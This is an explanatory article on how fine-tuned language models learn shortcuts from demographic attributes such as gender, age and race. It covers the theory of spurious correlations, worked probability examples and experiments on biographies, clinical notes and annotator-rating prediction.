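# Shortcut learning from demographic attributes in fine-tuned language models

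## What it means to learn from the group instead of the task

Shortcut learning from demographic attributes is a failure in which a fine-tuned language model predicts an answer from facts about a person's social group, such as age, gender, race or education, when the task called for other evidence. A language model is a neural network that developers first train on very large amounts of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training for a particular job. The failure can arise when the fine-tuning examples include group information alongside the answers.

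The invented example below follows the format that *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used to train a model to predict how individual people rate texts.

> Annotator: white, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree
> Text: Nobody asked you, so do us all a favour and log off.
> Label: 4

The top two lines are the input. The last line is the target label, which the model should learn to predict. Here it is a rating of offensiveness from 1 to 5. The annotator is the person who chose that label for the text. Her race, age band, gender and education are demographic attributes, which are recorded or inferable facts about a person's social group. A group is all the people or texts that share one value of an attribute, such as all the women. A cell is one combination of an attribute value and a label, such as women who answered 4.

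Both the rudeness of the remark and the description of the rater in the line above it could help a model predict the 4. If most of the fours in the training data come from women in their forties, a model can get many of them right while ignoring the remark.

### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on pairs of an input and a desired output. The model converts the input x, layer by layer, into a long list of numbers, its internal representation h(x). Developers can then have the model write the label as a word. For ratings and categories they often attach a prediction head instead, a small trainable layer that turns the representation into a label. In its simplest form the head computes

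p(y | x) = softmax(W h(x) + b)

where W and b are trainable weights and softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With a five-point scale, W has five rows, one for each rating. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, −log p(y | x) for the correct label y, averaged over the examples. That quantity depends only on the probability of the correct label. It has no term for where in the input the probability came from, so a 4 that the model derives from the persona line lowers the loss exactly as much as a 4 that it derives from the insult.

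Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many studies in this field use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA keeps an original weight matrix M fixed and adds a scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A, giving M + (α/r)BA, where r is the small inner dimension of B and A and α is a scaling constant. Orlikowski and colleagues set r to 8. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, B and A then hold about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in M. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained about one million parameters of a one-billion-parameter model to predict type 2 diabetes from hospital notes.

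Training only a few parameters does not by itself prevent a model from learning from the group. A rule that links a group to a label is very simple, and if the frozen representation already separates women from men, even a prediction head trained alone can use that difference.

### How attributes enter the training data

A model can get demographic information most directly from the prompt. A persona line may state the attribute outright, as may a clinical note that opens with a patient's age and sex. For example, *BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a persona defined by gender, age, education or rural residence and has it predict whether such a person would believe a news claim.

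Text can also reveal demographic attributes indirectly, through names, pronouns, dialect or the societies listed on a CV. In a professional biography, for example, the job responsibilities indicate the occupation, while names and pronouns indicate gender (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*). *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that models' internal features for race and ethnicity are spread out, and that models differ in whether they emphasise geography, language, culture or history. Deleting the obvious words may therefore leave many other cues to the attribute. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a hiring tool developed by Amazon that kept favouring men even without applicants' names, because it could infer gender from the names of all-women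 colleges.

Such associations may also spread beyond the exact words in the fine-tuning data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, found that a fine-tuned model gives similar representations to different words for one concept. In their example, a model trained on favourable restaurant reviews of burgers and salsa wrongly labels a complaint about a "Thai steak" as positive, though that phrase never appeared in training. A model that links "she" to a label could presumably link a woman's first name to it in the same way.

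Sometimes the attribute describes the annotator rather than anyone in the text, and is stored next to the rating. Orlikowski and colleagues assembled 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators, with each annotator's age, gender, race and education. Developers can choose whether to include those facts in the input, as in the opening example. Leaving them out does not make the labels neutral, because if one group judged most of the texts on a topic, the labels for that topic will reflect that group's rating habits.

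Finally, an attribute can be a second prediction target. Developers add a second head that predicts the attribute from the same representation the main head uses, either to strengthen the attribute information in that representation or to weaken it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, used a head that predicts age to do both in models that read chest X-rays. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which uses LoRA to fine-tune a model for images and text, trains a classifier to recover the attribute and penalises the main model when the classifier succeeds. In *BELIEFSIM*, the extra target is a group's typical answers to survey questions, which the model learns before it sees any task labels (two-stage training).

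### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

The general account of shortcut learning comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who noticed that many apparently separate failures of neural networks had the same form. They sort the rules a network might learn by which data each rule works on. Of the rules that fit the training data, only some also work on new data from the same source, which is what an ordinary test set contains, and fewer still work on data that differ systematically from the training set. A shortcut is a rule that works on the ordinary test set but fails on the systematically different data. In their toy demonstration, a network had to tell stars from moons, and the training images always showed stars in the top right or bottom left corner. The researchers intended the network to learn shape, but it learned location, so it did well on similar images and dropped to random guessing when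 position no longer indicated the answer.

A similar example with people uses 200 biographies, of 90 male attorneys, 10 female attorneys, 10 male nurses and 90 female nurses. A model that labels every man an attorney and every woman a nurse is right on 180 of them. It will also score about 90% on a random test set from the same source, so the score doesn't show that the model is using only gender. On biographies in which half the people in each profession are women, its accuracy is 50%.

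A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data that makes such a rule work, and a *shortcut* is the model's use of that pattern. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalizes this distinction. It defines a correlation between an input feature and the label as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when the model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The definition does not depend on the correlation's strength, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

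The survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. For example, most nurses are women. But if a company happened to collect its offensive comments from older annotators and its harmless ones from younger annotators, the correlation between age and label would exist only in its data. Collecting more data from the wider population would remove that correlation but not the one between nursing and gender.

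All of this depends on the word "intended", and researchers do not agree on what it should mean. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on that meaning. Researchers more often objected that a correlation would fail on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or was one a human would not use (53). Many papers gave more than one reason.

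A shortcut here is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, and that may stop predicting the label in other data.

### When an attribute is real evidence

A model can therefore use an attribute without taking a shortcut. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and Brown and colleagues point out that a diagnostic model that ignores these differences may become less accurate. The law also sometimes requires treating groups differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, cite the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They built a set of 16,000 questions to measure whether models recognise such cases, and found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire on these questions. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026),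 uses the value-based questions from that set, some of which warrant treating groups differently while others require treating them equally. It omits the factual questions because a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacked the fact.

For any attribute, we need to ask whether the task calls for using its link to the label, and whether that link will hold where the model is going to be used. The answers can differ. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so the correlation between mentioning them and toxicity is stable. But as Bell and Wang note, a moderation model that relies on this correlation will flag harmless posts containing the word "gay". This is an error because the task is to judge what the post says.

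Whether a correlation is a shortcut also depends on the task, even when the data stay the same. In the opening example, the task is to predict how one woman would rate a remark. If women of her age generally judge such remarks more harshly, her age and gender are fair but weak evidence about her answer. If the pattern comes from three harsh raters who happened to be in the training set, it is a shortcut. If the task were instead to decide whether the remark breaks a forum's rules, the annotator's age would be irrelevant either way.

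Brown and colleagues define shortcut learning differently for medicine, where an attribute may be partly a cause of disease and partly a convenient proxy. They count any effect of the attribute as shortcut learning if it changes fairness without considerably improving performance. This definition is practical, but someone has to decide how much improvement is considerable, so two hospitals could judge the same model differently.

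A counterfactual swap, which changes only the attribute in an input and compares the two predictions, can show that a model uses the attribute. But Borah and colleagues caution that a changed prediction may reflect either a real correlation or a spurious one, so researchers still have to judge which it is.

### Unequal errors and older stereotypes

A higher error rate on one group doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut, though people often infer one from it. The group may instead have fewer training examples, noisier labels or cases that are harder to tell apart. Brown and colleagues examined a skin-disease model that was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. A shortcut seemed likely, because acne patients in the training data were 18.6 years younger on average than the rest, and the model's representation contained a good deal of information about age. But when the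 researchers varied the amount of that information, the gap between age groups did not change systematically, so something else was responsible for it.

A model can also rely on gender and still be equally accurate for men and women. In the invented set of biographies, the rule "men are attorneys, women are nurses" is right for 90 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women, but it mislabels every female attorney and every male nurse. Accuracy for each combination of gender and occupation is therefore more informative than accuracy for each gender.

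Stereotypes that a model has before fine-tuning differ from shortcuts it learns during fine-tuning. Chaturvedi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a general model not fine-tuned for their task, prompts that stated a single attribute and no medical evidence, and looked at what it wrote about diabetes risk. It sometimes wrote that white Americans have the higher rate and sometimes that Black and Hispanic Americans do, and its answers about men and women were also inconsistent. They describe such associations as possible shortcuts from pretraining, which is a broader use of the word. A shortcut from fine-tuning should follow the fine-tuning data, even against the stereotype, so a model trained on data in which most nurses are men should lean towards "nurse" for men. Running the same test before and after fine-tuning helps to separate the two, although they can also reinforce each other.

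### Where the problem matters

In job screening and content moderation, developers usually want the model to ignore the attribute, and the errors fall on people who do not fit the training pattern. Clinical prediction is harder because age, sex and ancestry can be both risk factors and proxies at once. Corrections there remain partial. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), which treats gender as a spurious feature in clinical text, reports that its method reduces such errors but does not eliminate them, and recommends further validation before any clinical use.

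Researchers who use a model to simulate survey respondents, such as a rural voter or an older reader, put the demographic attribute in the prompt on purpose. They can't remove it, because the simulation depends on it. Borah and colleagues warn that training on demographics and target labels together can lead the model to connect the two directly, instead of through the beliefs that are supposed to explain why one person accepts a claim and another does not.

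## How a correlation becomes a prediction rule

A model can learn a demographic shortcut even when its training goes as planned. If an attribute helps predict the label in the training data, and the rest of the input leaves some doubt about the label, the rule with the lowest loss uses the attribute. Matton and colleagues worked out how much such a rule changes each prediction.

### How far an attribute shifts a prediction

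Consider a classifier that has to decide whether a biography describes an attorney (Y = 1) or a paralegal (Y = 0). Let c be the job-related content of the text and s the gender that its names and pronouns indicate. Assume that content and gender are independent given the label. This means that male and female attorneys describe the same kinds of work in the same way, and that male and female paralegals do too. Bayes' rule then gives

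P(Y=1 | c, s) / P(Y=0 | c, s) = [P(Y=1 | c) / P(Y=0 | c)] × [P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0)]

The left side is the odds of "attorney" given the whole text. On the right, the odds given the content alone are multiplied by a ratio that depends only on gender. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds(whole text) = log-odds(content) + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0)]

A classifier that fits its training data well will reproduce these probabilities, so it adds λ(man) to every man's score and λ(woman) to every woman's, whatever else the biography contains. If the internal representation already separates men from women, a prediction head alone can produce the whole shift.

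Suppose men are 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the training data. Then λ is log(0.95/0.05) = log 19, about +2.94, for men and about −2.94 for women. If the content of a biography gives a 30% chance of "attorney", or odds of 3 to 7, the model multiplies those odds by 19 for a man, to get 89%, and divides them by 19 for a woman, to get 2%. With a milder skew, where men are 70% of attorneys and 30% of paralegals, the factor is 7/3, and the probabilities for the same biography are 50% for a man and 16% for a woman.

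| Chance of "attorney" from content alone | 95/5 skew, man | 95/5 skew, woman | 70/30 skew, man | 70/30 skew, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 99% | 32% | 95% | 79% |

The shift in log-odds is the same in every row, but it affects the prediction most where the content is ambiguous. With the stronger skew and a 50% cut-off, the model labels a man an attorney whenever the content alone implies more than a 5% chance that he is one, but it labels a woman an attorney only when the content implies more than a 95% chance.

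These shifts are correct only for data with the same skew. If gender is unrelated to occupation, the correct shift is zero. If the correlation is reversed, the correct shift has the opposite sign, so the model's log-odds are off by twice λ, or about 5.9.

Real data can violate the independence assumption. For example, if the female attorneys in a dataset practised family law more often than the male ones, gender would also change what a mention of family law implies, and no single constant would describe gender's effect. Models also fit their training data imperfectly, so they may use an attribute more or less than the formula specifies.

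### The Bias in Bios dataset

Matton and colleagues tested this on real biographies from *Bias in Bios*, a widely used dataset. To build it, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 28 common occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which allowed only two categories. A classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which names the job.

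The original study trained three kinds of classifier that predate large language models. For each occupation, it compared the true positive rates for women and men, meaning the share of each group that the classifier labeled correctly. The larger the proportion of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers did on its women relative to its men. This correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86 when the text included names and pronouns, and it was weaker but still present when the researchers deleted those words.

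Such gaps can make an existing imbalance look larger. Suppose women are 20% of an occupation, and a classifier correctly identifies 60% of the women and 80% of the men. Women will then be about 16% of the people it correctly identifies. A recruiter who searched with that classifier would see a smaller share of women than the occupation actually has.

The natural gender skew between attorneys and paralegals is also large. After Matton and colleagues removed duplicates, the training portion had 13,064 male and 8,105 female attorneys, but only 173 male and 973 female paralegals. Men are therefore 62% of attorneys and 15% of paralegals, which makes λ about +1.41 for men and −0.80 for women. If the independence assumption held, a biography whose content gave a 30% chance of "attorney" would score 64% for a man and 16% for a woman.

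### Fine-tuning on a 95% skew

For their main experiment, Matton and colleagues made the skew stronger and controlled it exactly. They used 1,000 training biographies for each occupation, with men as 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals. Because some combinations of gender and occupation were too rare, they had the language model Claude Opus rewrite some biographies to change the person's gender. They did this for the same number of biographies in each occupation, so that traces of the editing would not predict the label. They also removed the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "paralegal", because leaving them in would have made the task trivial.

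They then fine-tuned all the weights of six open models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. They computed the loss on the whole input and the label in one version, and on only the label in the other.

The test set had three versions, each with 291 biographies of attorneys and 291 of paralegals. In the matched version, the link between gender and occupation was the same as in training. In the balanced version, there was no link. In the reversed version, 276 of the 291 attorneys were women and 276 of the 291 paralegals were men. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models. AUROC here is the chance that a model ranks a random attorney as more attorney-like than a random paralegal, so guessing gives 0.5.

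| Fine-tuning data | Loss | Matched test | Balanced test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| 95% skew | All words | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| 95% skew | Label only | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Balanced | All words | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |
| Balanced | Label only | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

After training on the skewed data with the all-words loss, the models ranked the paralegal above the attorney in almost three out of four pairs from the reversed test set. The same models had ranked most pairs correctly before fine-tuning, and they scored about 0.94 when fine-tuned the same way on balanced data. The task was therefore learnable, and the skew caused the failure. The matched test did not reveal this failure, because the models trained on skewed data scored highest there. The first row also shows a mild stereotype from pretraining, since the models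 did slightly better when the men were attorneys even before fine-tuning.

The size of the drop is close to what the formula implies. When the researchers average each prediction over a male and a female version of the biography, the skewed models reach an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.945. If content alone would give an AUROC in that range, and the log-odds from content follow bell curves, shifts of ±2.94 should lower the reversed AUROC to between 0.28 and 0.46. For a 75% skew, where λ is only ±1.10, the same rough calculation gives 0.80 to 0.88. Matton and colleagues measured 0.878 for that skew with the all-words loss and 0.837 with the label-only loss. The harm therefore grows slowly at first, then steeply once the shift from gender is larger than the evidence in a typical biography.

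A weaker skew is enough to seriously harm performance when the content is harder to judge. The same researchers trained the models to grade solutions to maths problems, each followed by a sentence giving someone's opinion of the solution. That opinion is not a demographic attribute, but it can act as a shortcut in the same way. With a 75% skew, the reversed AUROC was 0.380 with the all-words loss and 0.585 with the label-only loss, compared with 0.694 and 0.790 after balanced training. Part of this effect came from pretraining, as the models already tended to agree with the stated opinion before fine-tuning.

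The figure of 0.271 does not estimate how badly a deployed system would behave, because it depends on a skew well above the natural one, the removal of the most informative words, and a test set that almost completely reverses the training pattern. Matton and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so the difference between the two losses may be partly due to chance. The experiment still shows that 2,000 skewed examples are enough to make gender outweigh content in models that had previously relied mostly on content.

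### Why training finds the attribute early

Models sometimes learn a shortcut even in tasks where the content settles the answer, because of the order in which training picks up features. The formula doesn't capture this effect, since it describes a model that has finished learning and fits its data well. In such a model, a shift of 2.94 hardly matters next to overwhelming evidence from the content.

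*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows this with a very small model. Each input contains a content feature, which always agrees with the label, and a shortcut feature, which agrees with it in a share α of the examples. The content feature has strength β_c and the shortcut has strength β_s, where strength is the size of the number the model receives. Labels are +1 or −1, and the model is linear. If the weights start at zero, the first training step moves the content weight in proportion to β_c and the shortcut weight in proportion to β_s(2α − 1). The shortcut therefore gets the larger push when

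β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

With a 95% skew, the shortcut needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the content to outweigh it in the first training step, compared with 2.5 times with a 70% skew. In simulations, the model's behaviour changed at about these thresholds.

Demographic attributes tend to be strong in this sense. A persona line gives the gender in one word, at the same point in every input, so the model doesn't have to combine evidence from several sentences to find it. In a biography, the pronouns repeat the cue. Pretraining also favors a clear representation of gender, because it helps the model predict whether the next pronoun will be "he" or "she". Telling a paralegal from an attorney by their duties, with the job titles removed, is harder.

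Once a model uses the attribute, training also pushes it less strongly to learn the content. Each example pushes the model's score by the difference between the correct answer and the predicted probability. If the model has learned nothing and predicts 50%, that difference is 0.5 on every example. If it uses only gender on data with a 95% skew, the difference is 0.05 on the 95% of examples that fit the pattern and 0.95 on the rest, an average of about 0.1. The push towards learning the content has fallen by about four-fifths, even though the model has learned nothing about the work people do. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same effect in language modelling, where the loss drops as soon as the model finds one usable pattern, such as a familiar phrase, while features that require reasoning may remain unlearned.

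Fine-tuning can also reuse an ability the model already has, which takes less change than building a new one. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) trained small models on artificial tasks and then fine-tuned them on data with a spurious correlation. When the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored some of the original behaviour and worsened performance on the new task. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability that exploited the correlation. If gender works the same way, a model that already represents gender would only need to learn how to connect it to the label during fine-tuning.

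### Ease of extraction and counter-evidence

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules before complex ones. Applying this idea to a particular dataset requires a measure of how easily a given model can learn a feature. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed such a measure, called extractability, in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. Starting from the pretrained model, they trained a classifier to detect the feature and counted how many bits it would take to transmit the feature's values with the classifier's help. An easily extracted feature takes few bits because the classifier becomes accurate after only a few examples.

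Their other measure was counter-evidence, the share of training examples in which the shortcut appears without the real feature. If being a man is the shortcut for "attorney", male paralegals are the counter-evidence. Matton and colleagues' skewed training set had 50 of them among 2,000 biographies, or 2.5%.

In an artificial task, Lovering and colleagues trained a network to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. The network made no errors when the real feature was equally simple (the presence of the number 1), even if only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. But when the real feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, which is much harder to detect, the network kept using the shortcut even when a large part of the data contradicted it.

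Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned four pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 datasets with different pairs of real and shortcut features. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counter-evidence the model needed to become almost perfect. The model needed less counter-evidence when the real feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In some pairs the real feature was the easier one, and the models used it even when the training data contained no counter-evidence. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They could have tested this by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning.

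The same 95% skew should therefore do more damage when the attribute is explicit and the real evidence is subtle than when the evidence is as plain as the attribute, for example in a biography that names the person's job.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated justified use of a feature from excessive use. They generated data with two features whose reliability and ease of extraction they could set independently, then compared a trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They counted only the network's additional reliance on the easier feature as shortcut bias. By this standard, the shift λ is justified as long as the training skew holds. The networks exceeded it, and when the easier feature was prominent enough, they preferred it even though it was less reliable than the alternative. Linear models showed little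 of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it, and deeper networks showed more. These experiments used synthetic data and images, so they do not measure how large the excess is in a fine-tuned language model.

### Whether more data or larger models help

Collecting more data can make a network drop a simple shortcut, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule, in bits, is

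cost = L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of extra bits per label that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. A simple shortcut has a small L and a large D. A rule based on the real evidence has a large L and a small D, so it becomes the cheaper one when N is large enough.

Suppose the content of a biography determines every label, but the content rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the rule "men are attorneys". The number of examples needed before the content rule gives a shorter total description of the rule and labels depends on the skew. If gender predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, the gender rule needs about 0.29 extra bits per label, so the content rule gives the shorter description after about 7,000 examples. If gender is right 70% of the time, the gender rule needs 0.88 extra bits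 per label, and about 2,300 examples are enough.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of coloured digits, and the networks switched features in the predicted order. The theory also implies that more data can make matters worse, because with enough examples a network will learn complicated cues that are specific to its training data if they improve its predictions. The same should hold for gender whenever the content leaves some doubt. More biographies with the same skew would then only help the model estimate λ more precisely.

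The training algorithm also matters, but its effect varies. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared standard gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns several features at a similar pace. The task was again to classify digits, with an added pixel as the shortcut. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

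Evidence on model size is mixed. *Think Twice* (2023) found that, in question answering, larger models with more pretraining generally relied less on biased features, with exceptions such as RoBERTa-Large. Newer models still absorb social patterns from narrow fine-tuning data. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users also shifted its political leaning on unrelated topics. Lovering and colleagues' account remains plausible for current large models, but no one appears to have repeated their measurements on them.

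The closest available test varies the amount of contaminated data, not the ease of extraction. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with an artificial pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They conclude that models "often but not always" get worse with more contamination. With supervised fine-tuning, mean accuracy fell clearly on three datasets, rose or barely changed on four, and was zero at both contamination levels on the other two.

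Accuracy dropped most on a reading task where the correct response to every contaminated example was "no answer". Mean accuracy fell from 46.5% to 10.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter model did worst, falling from 47.2% to 7.0%. At the other extreme, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 53.8% to 64.3% when 90% of the training examples had answers between 1 and 5. Requiring correct answers to contain a common word such as "the" made almost no difference, presumably because a model can include the word and still solve the problem.

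Most of these patterns are in the answers the models learn to write, while a demographic attribute is usually part of the input, so the results provide little evidence of how much a given gender skew would harm a classifier. They do count against the idea that the skew alone determines the harm, or that a 70-billion-parameter model is safe because of its size.

### Drug use in clinical notes

Nobody sets the skew in natural data, and fine-tuning may weaken a shortcut the model already had. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models read the social history section of hospital notes and classify the patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. They measured the false positive rate, which is how often a model reported drug use when human annotators had found none. Mentions of alcohol and smoking were a strong shortcut. The table shows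 the rates for Llama 3.1 8B before and after LoRA fine-tuning on notes of this kind.

| Notes that record | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use | 73.1% | 32.4% |
| No or unknown alcohol use | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| Smoking | 74.1% | 36.4% |
| No or unknown smoking | 33.7% | 7.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced every kind of error and narrowed the gaps in percentage points, but widened them in relative terms. Before fine-tuning, a false report of drug use was about twice as likely for smokers as for other patients, and afterwards it was five times as likely. One possible reason is that the training notes included many people who drink or smoke but do not use drugs, although drug use was still more common among drinkers and smokers than among others. Fine-tuning would then correct an exaggerated association between drinking or smoking and drug use, but leave a smaller one.

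To check whether the mentions of alcohol themselves mattered, Sakib and colleagues deleted them, and the fine-tuned model's false positive rate for drinkers fell from 32.4% to 26.9%. That is still more than twice the rate for other patients, so either the notes contained further cues or drinkers' notes were harder to classify for other reasons. Asking a larger model that they had not fine-tuned, Llama 3.1 70B, to reason step by step also lowered its false positive rate for drinkers, from 66.2% to 33.8%.

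The errors also differed by gender. Among patients who drank, the fine-tuned model falsely reported drug use for 38 of 104 men (36.5%) and 9 of 41 women (22.0%). Among smokers, it did so for 45 of 105 men (42.9%) and 14 of 57 women (24.6%). Sakib and colleagues interpret this as the model inappropriately using gender as a signal, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence about alcohol. The difference among drinkers could plausibly be due to chance, though the difference among smokers is harder to explain that way.

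The direction of the gap also varied between models. Qwen-72B, which the researchers gave three worked examples but did not fine-tune, made false reports more often about women who drank (68.3%) than about men who drank (60.6%). The researchers took each patient's gender from linked hospital records, so some notes may not have revealed it to the model. They also did not test whether changing the gender in a note changed the prediction, so the gap could equally come from differences in what clinicians write about men and women.

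## When the label is a person's own answer: attributes as identifiers and as stereotypes

The correct label for a biography does not depend on who reads it. When the label is a person's own answer, such as how offensive they find a comment or how much they trust banks, developers, as in BELIEFSIM, give the model the person's attributes in the hope that it will learn how people's backgrounds relate to their answers.

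Training a model to predict a person's own answers from her attributes can fail in two opposite ways. The model may use the attributes to identify one particular person, learning her habits but nothing about her age group or education. Or it may treat the attributes as if they determined the answer, and predict the same response for everyone in a group.

### How four attributes can single out one person

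One of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used contains ratings from 261 people of how intimate various tweets seemed to them. Suppose that half of the people in such a pool are women, one in eight is aged 35 to 39, one in fifteen is Asian and one in six has a graduate degree. If these attributes are independent, the expected number of people with all four is

261 × 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/15 × 1/6 ≈ 0.18

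So often nobody will have this profile (combination of attributes), and anyone who does will usually be the only one. The shares are invented, but the real pool contains exactly one Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, and 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. The ten most common profiles cover 85 annotators, all of them white.

Each annotator rated about 48 tweets, so a training set with 70% of the tweets would include about 34 ratings from each person. Every training example that begins "asian, 35 to 39 years old, a woman, a graduate degree" has a rating from the same woman. If she gives low ratings, the model can learn to associate this description with low ratings, just as it could with her name.

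### Four input formats and two ways to divide the data

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether this happens on five tasks.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Ratings | Ratings per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 1,993 tweets | 261 | 12,516 | 48 |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | 13,036 | 50 |
| Politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 25,042 | 49 |
| Safety | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 | 36,050 | 347 |
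| Sentiment | 14,071 tweets | 1,481 | 60,654 | 41 |

The safety labels are "yes", "unsure" and "no", and the other tasks use five-point scales. (The paper is inconsistent about the safety annotators, and lists 123 of them in its data splits.)

For each task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a prediction head on four input formats. One contained only the text, and the other three added the annotator's race, age, gender and education, a number identifying the annotator (such as "unique identifier 72"), or both. They trained every version 30 times with different random seeds to detect small differences. They scored the models by macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible rating, with equal weight for rare and common ratings. The F1 score for a rating combines the share of the model's predictions of that rating that are correct with the share of true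 cases it finds.

They also divided the data in two ways. The instance split tested on new texts labelled by annotators who also appeared in training. The annotator split tested on annotators who did not appear in training, although the texts they labelled could. For intimacy, the annotator split had 182 people for training, 26 for tuning and 53 for testing.

| Added to the text | Annotators seen in training | New annotators |
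|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Small gain on all five tasks | Negligible change |
| ID | Much larger gain | Negligible change |
| ID and attributes | About the same as ID alone | Negligible change |

An ID should not help with a new annotator, because the model has never seen that number. Attributes could have helped, because the training data held many ratings from people who shared the new annotators' age, gender or education. If women in their fifties judged politeness in a distinctive way, the model could have learned that from some of them and applied it to others.

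A developer who used only the instance split would have concluded that the model had learned how demographics shape opinions. The ordinary test set in the biography experiments was misleading in the same way, although the shortcut there failed when the correlation was reversed, while this one fails on new people.

The researchers also ran a smaller check with Mistral 7B on two tasks and found the same pattern for annotators seen in training. Without fine-tuning, attributes mostly had no effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model or made it slightly worse, except on politeness, where they raised the score by about three points.

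### Unique and common profiles

Orlikowski and colleagues compared two sets of annotators in the instance split to find out what the model had learned from the attributes. Each person in the "unique" set had a combination of age, gender, race and education that no other test annotator had. People in the "frequent" set had one of the five most common profiles for most tasks, one of the top three for safety, and the most common profile for sentiment, which 86 people shared. Adding attributes to the text produced large gains for the unique set but no consistent or substantial gains for the frequent set.

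A simple model shows why this points to identification. Suppose that each rating is a sum:

rating = text effect + group effect + personal effect + noise

Let σ² be the variance of the personal effects, which measure how much harsher or more lenient people are than others like them. If k training annotators share a profile, the model can learn only their average personal effect from that profile. Using this average for one of those k people lowers the expected squared error by σ²/k. The reduction is the full σ² when k is 1, but only σ²/16 for the 16 young white women in the intimacy data. For a new person with the same profile, using the average raises the expected squared error by σ²/k, because it is based only on other people's effects.

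A group effect, by contrast, would help with both seen and new people, and it would not shrink as more people shared the profile. If anything, the model could estimate it better for common profiles, because it would have more people to learn from. The gains that Orlikowski and colleagues found were limited to people the model had seen and were largest where k was 1, which is the pattern personal effects would produce.

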